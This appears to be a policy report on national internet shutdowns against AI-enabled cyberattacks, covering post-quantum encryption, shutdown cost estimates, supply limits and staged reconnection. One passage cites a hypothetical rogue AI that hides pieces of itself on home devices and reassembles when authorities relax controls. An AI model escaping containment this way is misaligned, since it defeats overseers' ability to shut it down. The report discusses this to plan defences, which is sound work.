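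Both the companies and the agencies recommend *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The labs state that their undisclosed findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards, and they plan to move their own systems over by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. However, Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, a smaller setback that produced no practical attack. The company is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers called the work interesting but no threat to anything in use.

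If a cryptographic method is broken in the future, the harm will depend on what the link carries. An intruder can record a ministry's secret messages today and read them once the encryption is broken, so replacing it may already be overdue. A command to open a circuit breaker is worthless to an intruder by the next day. The danger for control links is that an attacker could forge the control room's digital signature and send its own commands. A utility is safe from this if it replaces the signature method before anyone can break it.

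That makes it important to buy equipment whose encryption can be changed. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to list the encryption methods they use and to decide what to do about devices that can't take updates. A utility can also encrypt a link twice, using methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. A dedicated cable is still worth its price for the few links whose misuse could wreck a generator or poison a city's water.

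## The cost of staying cut off, and reconnecting safely

A government that has cut its foreign links must decide every day whether to stay disconnected. The economic damage grows with time, and intruders may still be inside its networks when the links reopen.

### Pricing a shutdown

Most estimates start from the *digital share*, the part of a country's output that comes from internet business. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, used shares ranging from 1.5 percent in Indonesia to 12.4 percent in the United Kingdom. For annual output *G*, a shutdown of *t* days, a digital share *d*, and *m* dollars of knock-on loss for each dollar of direct loss, the cost is

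*G* × (*t* ÷ 365) × *d* × (1 + *m*).

West set *m* at 1.54, based on a 2009 finding that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. This figure suits a lasting loss better than a brief one, because a café doesn't lay off waiters when the office next door is offline for a day. But the formula leaves out lower productivity and lost investor confidence, so West considers the results conservative.

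Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), written for Facebook, estimated the loss from a disruption by scaling down findings on how internet access affects economies over many years. It put the loss at 1.9 percent of a day's output in a highly connected country and 0.4 percent in a poorly connected one.

The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, uses statistics to separate the effect of a shutdown from that of the unrest that often accompanies it. Its method predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then measures how output varies with the prediction. This assumes that elections and past shutdowns don't affect the economy in other ways, which is doubtful. In its example, ten days without internet cost India $83 million, about 0.03 percent of output over those days. The figure is low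 partly because the formula multiplies the loss by 35 percent, the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, even though that share has no bearing on what a single shutdown costs.

An earlier paper from the same organisation, *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), gave a very different estimate, an average loss of $86.58 per person for each day of shutdown across 92 countries. The average person in India produces less than a quarter of that in a day, so the estimate can only hold there if most of the damage comes after the shutdown.

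*Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023) studies a one-day internet shutdown that the Indian state of Rajasthan imposed in 2021 to prevent cheating in an exam. Using phone location data from around shops and other businesses, it found that activity was 25 to 35 percent lower along the edge of the affected area. This probably overstates the national loss, because some customers may have gone to businesses on the connected side or postponed their visits by a day.

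Estimates also depend on the age of the data. NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* raises West's digital shares for G20 countries by 10 percent for each year since publication. If the increases compound, a 5 percent share in 2016 becomes 13 percent by 2026, whether or not the actual share has grown that much.

### A worked example

An imaginary country produces $365 billion a year, or $1 billion a day. It cuts its foreign links, but its domestic network and payments keep working, imports still arrive and nobody attacks it. Exports count only for the value added at home, and domestic digital business excludes exports. All the percentages are assumptions.

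| Loss per day | Days 1–7 | Days 8–30 | Days 31–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic digital business (6% of output, half of which needs foreign services) | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Services exported online (4% of output, all lost) | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Goods exports (20% of output, of which 0%, 10% and then 30% is lost) | $0 | $20 million | $60 million |
| Knock-on losses (50 cents per dollar of the losses above) | $35 million | $45 million | $65 million |
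| Total | $105 million | $135 million | $195 million |

Goods exports hold up in the first week because ships sail with cargo that customers have already booked. They fall later as new orders fail to arrive.

One day of disconnection would cost $105 million, 30 days would cost $3.8 billion, and 90 days would cost $15.5 billion, or 4.3 percent of annual output. The 90-day estimate depends heavily on knock-on losses, falling to $10.4 billion without them and rising to $26.3 billion with West's multiplier. Because the daily cost nearly doubles over the 90 days, a threat that justified cutting the links may not justify a long disconnection.

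The next table applies the published figures to the same country. These figures are for the loss of the whole internet, and losses for the longer periods are one day's loss multiplied by the number of days.

| Basis of estimate | One day | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society (0.03% of output) | $0.3 million | $9 million | $27 million |
| Deloitte (1.9% of output) | $19 million | $570 million | $1.7 billion |
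| West (6% digital share) | $152 million | $4.6 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (30% of output) | $300 million | $9 billion | $27 billion |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest. There is also little experience of long shutdowns to check the figures against. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 83.1 percent of national shutdowns in those years lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days.

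Accidental breaks in undersea cables give better evidence on lost trade because no government chose their timing. The economist Joël Cariolle compared 164 economies between 2008 and 2019. According to Ferdi's *Les coûts économiques des ruptures de câbles sous-marins*, repairs took about eight days on average, but four to five years later output per person was still 4 to 6 percent below its earlier path. Affected countries lost foreign customers and suppliers, and some business moved to neighbouring countries. *Digital Disasters* (Cariolle, 2026) also found tighter credit and weaker ties with foreign banks.

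In the imaginary country, a 5 percent loss would come to $18 billion a year, more than the 90-day shutdown costs in the worked example. That is a surprisingly large effect for an eight-day fault, and other researchers need to confirm it. Countries with alternative routes, a local exchange point and cables under varied ownership absorbed the same shock. Alternative routes would not help a government that deliberately closes them all, but it could warn trading partners and keep a guarded line open for their orders.

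### What runs out first

Missed updates matter little while a network is disconnected, but each month of them makes its software more dangerous to reconnect. Microsoft releases its main security fixes monthly, so a network cut off for three months would miss about three rounds unless staff brought them in through a guarded gateway.

Software licences and website certificates stop working on fixed dates. Microsoft's subscription office programs normally have to contact the company at least every 30 days, after which users can read documents but not edit them. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and those from Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, last 90 days. Sites usually renew them after 60 days, so a certificate usually has between 30 and 90 days left. If renewals are spread evenly, the first certificates would expire 30 days into a cut, half by day 60 and all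 by day 90. A domestic issuer could replace them, but only if browsers already trusted it.

Normal wear uses up few spare parts. If a water company has 200 controllers and 3 percent fail each year, it can expect 1.5 failures in three months, and four spares would be enough 98 percent of the time. But if an attacker ruins 50 controllers on the first day, the company will be 46 spares short. Stocks for a cyberattack must therefore cover sabotage as well as wear. Foreign suppliers can still send parts by sea or air if someone can place the order.

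Staff tire sooner than most equipment wears out. The power company in the earlier example could run most of its substations by hand only if everyone worked 72 hours a week, a pace they might keep up for a few weeks.

Losing access to foreign AI would slow programmers almost at once. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the output of Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about 50 percent for two days, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). It then recovered, probably because users got round the ban with VPNs. VPNs would not work after a complete cut, and programmers now rely on AI far more, so the loss could last much longer unless the country ran its own models. Meanwhile, the rival's AI would keep improving. If the AI Security Institute's February 2026 trend holds, the length of hacking tasks that AI can handle will grow by more than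 half every three months.

Public tolerance for a shutdown has no fixed time limit. Iran stayed cut off for 87 days, but its government could suppress complaints. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre report that the longest shutdown recorded in a democracy, in Jammu and Kashmir, lasted more than 550 days, but most Indian voters lived elsewhere and stayed online. A national cut would affect every voter, and support would probably fade faster if no visible attack came.

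The limits in the next table are rough judgements for a country with a working domestic network and some stocks.

| Service | What sets the limit | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Online exports | Customers who go elsewhere | Days to weeks |
| Software development and security research | Access to foreign AI and research | Days, without domestic models |
| Power run by hand | Staff | Weeks |
| Office work | Licences | About a month |
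| Government and banking websites | Certificates | One to three months |
| Water | Treatment chemicals and spare parts | One to three months |
| The national cut as a whole | Public tolerance | Unknown |

Most of these limits are shorter than the three months Australia asks operators to plan for. The fixes for certificates and licences are mainly paperwork, so a government can arrange them cheaply in advance, but trained staff take years to replace.

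### When the threat is enough

A rival may not need to attack if a leaked plan or a few visible intrusions can persuade the government to cut every foreign link. The imaginary country would then be blockading itself, at a loss of $105 million on the first day. A naval blockade ties up ships and risks a battle, whereas AI-driven intrusion attempts can be cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against the AI Security Institute's hardest test network cost $168. Three false alarms a year, each followed by a ten-day cut, would cost the country about $3.4 billion, nearly 1 percent of annual output.

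How much the rival gains depends on its aim. If it wants to weaken the country's economy, it has succeeded. If it wants a political concession, disconnection has taken away its control over any code it planted. It can still offer to stop making threats, but the government cannot check that promise.

A prepared state can reduce the rival's gain by cutting fewer links for less time. Suppose it cuts all foreign links for three days while it fixes a flaw it has been warned about. For the other 87 days, it isolates only the control systems for power, water and payments, at an assumed $5 million a day. The total is $750 million, about 5 percent of the cost of the full 90-day cut. But three days must be enough to fix the flaw, and the rest of the economy is exposed again from the fourth day.

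A short disconnection also can't outlast a rival's lead in AI. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig calls the advantage of moving first with AI in cyber conflict "significant but perishable". The AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models trail the leading ones by 4 to 7 months, which suggests how long one generation of models keeps its advantage, but by then the leader will have a newer model. A government should therefore cut its links to complete a specific repair or get through a specific crisis, not to wait for its rival's advantage to disappear.

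The same idea appears in a proposal for the United States as a whole. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The strategy would deter conflict by making the AI sector more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. It would also keep leaders' long-term options open, and it does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

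During the Cold War, a country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike had less reason to launch in a panic. Similarly, a country whose power and payment systems can survive a digital attack has less reason to cut every link at the first warning, and its rival has less to gain from threatening it. The comparison is limited because a country could retaliate with its surviving missiles but can't retaliate with a working water supply.

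Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that handles AI-caused damage well could eventually overtake the first to develop advanced AI. The argument rests on the benefit a country gets from AI minus the damage. Long isolation would reduce both, so it would not give a country this kind of endurance.

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that when an AI system escapes human control, leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary emergency shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power will hold out. The same should be true when a hostile state attacks, and a rival has less reason to attack if it expects disconnection to be quick and bearable for its target.

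But making disconnection easier to authorise also makes it easier to overuse. If preparation halves the cost of a cut and the government then orders three times as many, the total cost rises by half. Russia and Iran have both used security powers to silence critics. Gruetzemacher suggests matching the threshold for a shutdown to the damage it would cause, and reserves automatic shutdowns mainly for accidents. Gruetzemacher also suggests that automatic shutdown mechanisms disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. That is sensible for an AI system running out of control, but on a country's foreign links it would let an attacker cut the country off by tampering with the mechanism.

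### Why reopening is dangerous

A cut stops intruders from using much of the access they have already gained, but doesn't remove that access. Stolen passwords work again as soon as outsiders can reach the login page, and a planted program that has tried to contact its controller every day of a three-month cut now connects. The attacker has had those three months to study the updates the country missed, and can see when the links return. The defenders are tired by then and under pressure to reopen quickly.

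Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the conditions that existed before the shutdown. In one hypothetical case, a rogue AI hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. The program reassembles the AI when the authorities appear to be relaxing their controls. A state attacker could use something simpler, such as an ordinary program that waits for a connection.

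Iran's longest known banking failures came after it reopened its internet, although nobody has shown that intruders used the restored links. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that Iranian networks began reconnecting almost simultaneously, though the number of visible computers took three weeks to build up. A country worried about intruders would do better to reconnect its networks in groups.

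### Reconnecting in stages

The first step in reconnecting safely is to find and remove intruders. Disconnection helps with the search because engineers can record every attempt to reach a foreign address and trace it to a computer. Much of this traffic will come from harmless programs looking for updates, but a hospital server that tries to contact an unknown address every night should be investigated. This method will miss a program that stays inactive until a set date. Investigators can copy the system to a separate machine and move its clock forward to see whether anything starts, though a careful attacker can write code that detects the changed clock.

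Staff then have to close every account that has no owner and change all the passwords, including those that devices use to log in to each other. They should do this from clean computers, since an intruder on an infected one could read the new passwords.

**2. Rebuild from offline copies.** A backup is safe only if staff made it before the intruder arrived. Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years, so a utility that keeps twelve monthly copies might have no clean one. It can instead reinstall programs from the makers' originals and take only data and settings from its backups. Staff still have to check the settings, because an intruder may have changed an alarm limit or added an account. Malicious code in a device's built-in software can survive a full reinstallation, so engineers may have to replace the device.

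Rebuilt systems should start with limited functions. Gruetzemacher recommends testing them in a "safe mode" until there is proof that the threat is gone. At a substation, for example, the control room could see readings but not send commands, while crews stay beside the breakers.

**3. Restore links in order of need.** The benefit of each link has to justify its risk. A reasonable order would be:

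- one-way delivery of security updates, which the country needs before it opens anything else
- a few whitelisted connections for medical supplies, foreign payments and customs
- exporters and the foreign cloud services that businesses rely on
- general public access
- remote access to control systems, which in many cases should stay closed for good

Reconnecting in small groups limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 organisations still have an intruder after the clean-up. If all 1,000 reconnect on the same day, the attacker regains ten footholds at once. If a randomly chosen group of 50 goes first, it has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If it does, the defenders can learn from that case while the other 950 are still disconnected.

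**4. Monitoring for reinfection.** Some intruders make contact so rarely that a week without contact is weak evidence that they are gone. If an intruder makes contact at random, on average once every 30 days, even monitoring that never misses a contact has a 79 percent chance of detecting nothing in the first week. That chance falls to 5 percent only after about 90 days. If every group waited 90 days for the one before it, reconnection would take years. A government therefore has to reconnect while it is still uncertain, and keep the crews, paper plans and isolation points ready in case it has to disconnect again.

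### Signs that it has failed

An early sign of failure is often a login that should be impossible, such as one from a closed account or from an engineer who is asleep. Failed attempts to use the old passwords show that somebody still has them. Other signs are rebuilt computers whose files no longer match the clean copy, unrelated organisations contacting the same new foreign address, and disappearing backups. In the worst case, the first sign is a second outage, as at Iran's banks around the start of July 2026.

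Counting the computers that respond to scans from abroad is a poor test of recovery. In Iran, the number visible to the scanning company Censys rose about sevenfold in the middle of one shutdown, although access did not improve, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*. After the links reopened, the number settled at about 3.6 times its level before the shutdowns. Operators should test whether patients can get prescriptions and customers can pay, and identify every newly visible device.

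If one group shows signs of an intruder, the government can disconnect that group and repeat the clean-up. If the same signs appear in several groups that used the same installation files, those files may be the source of the infection, and every organisation that used them has to disconnect and rebuild from a different copy.
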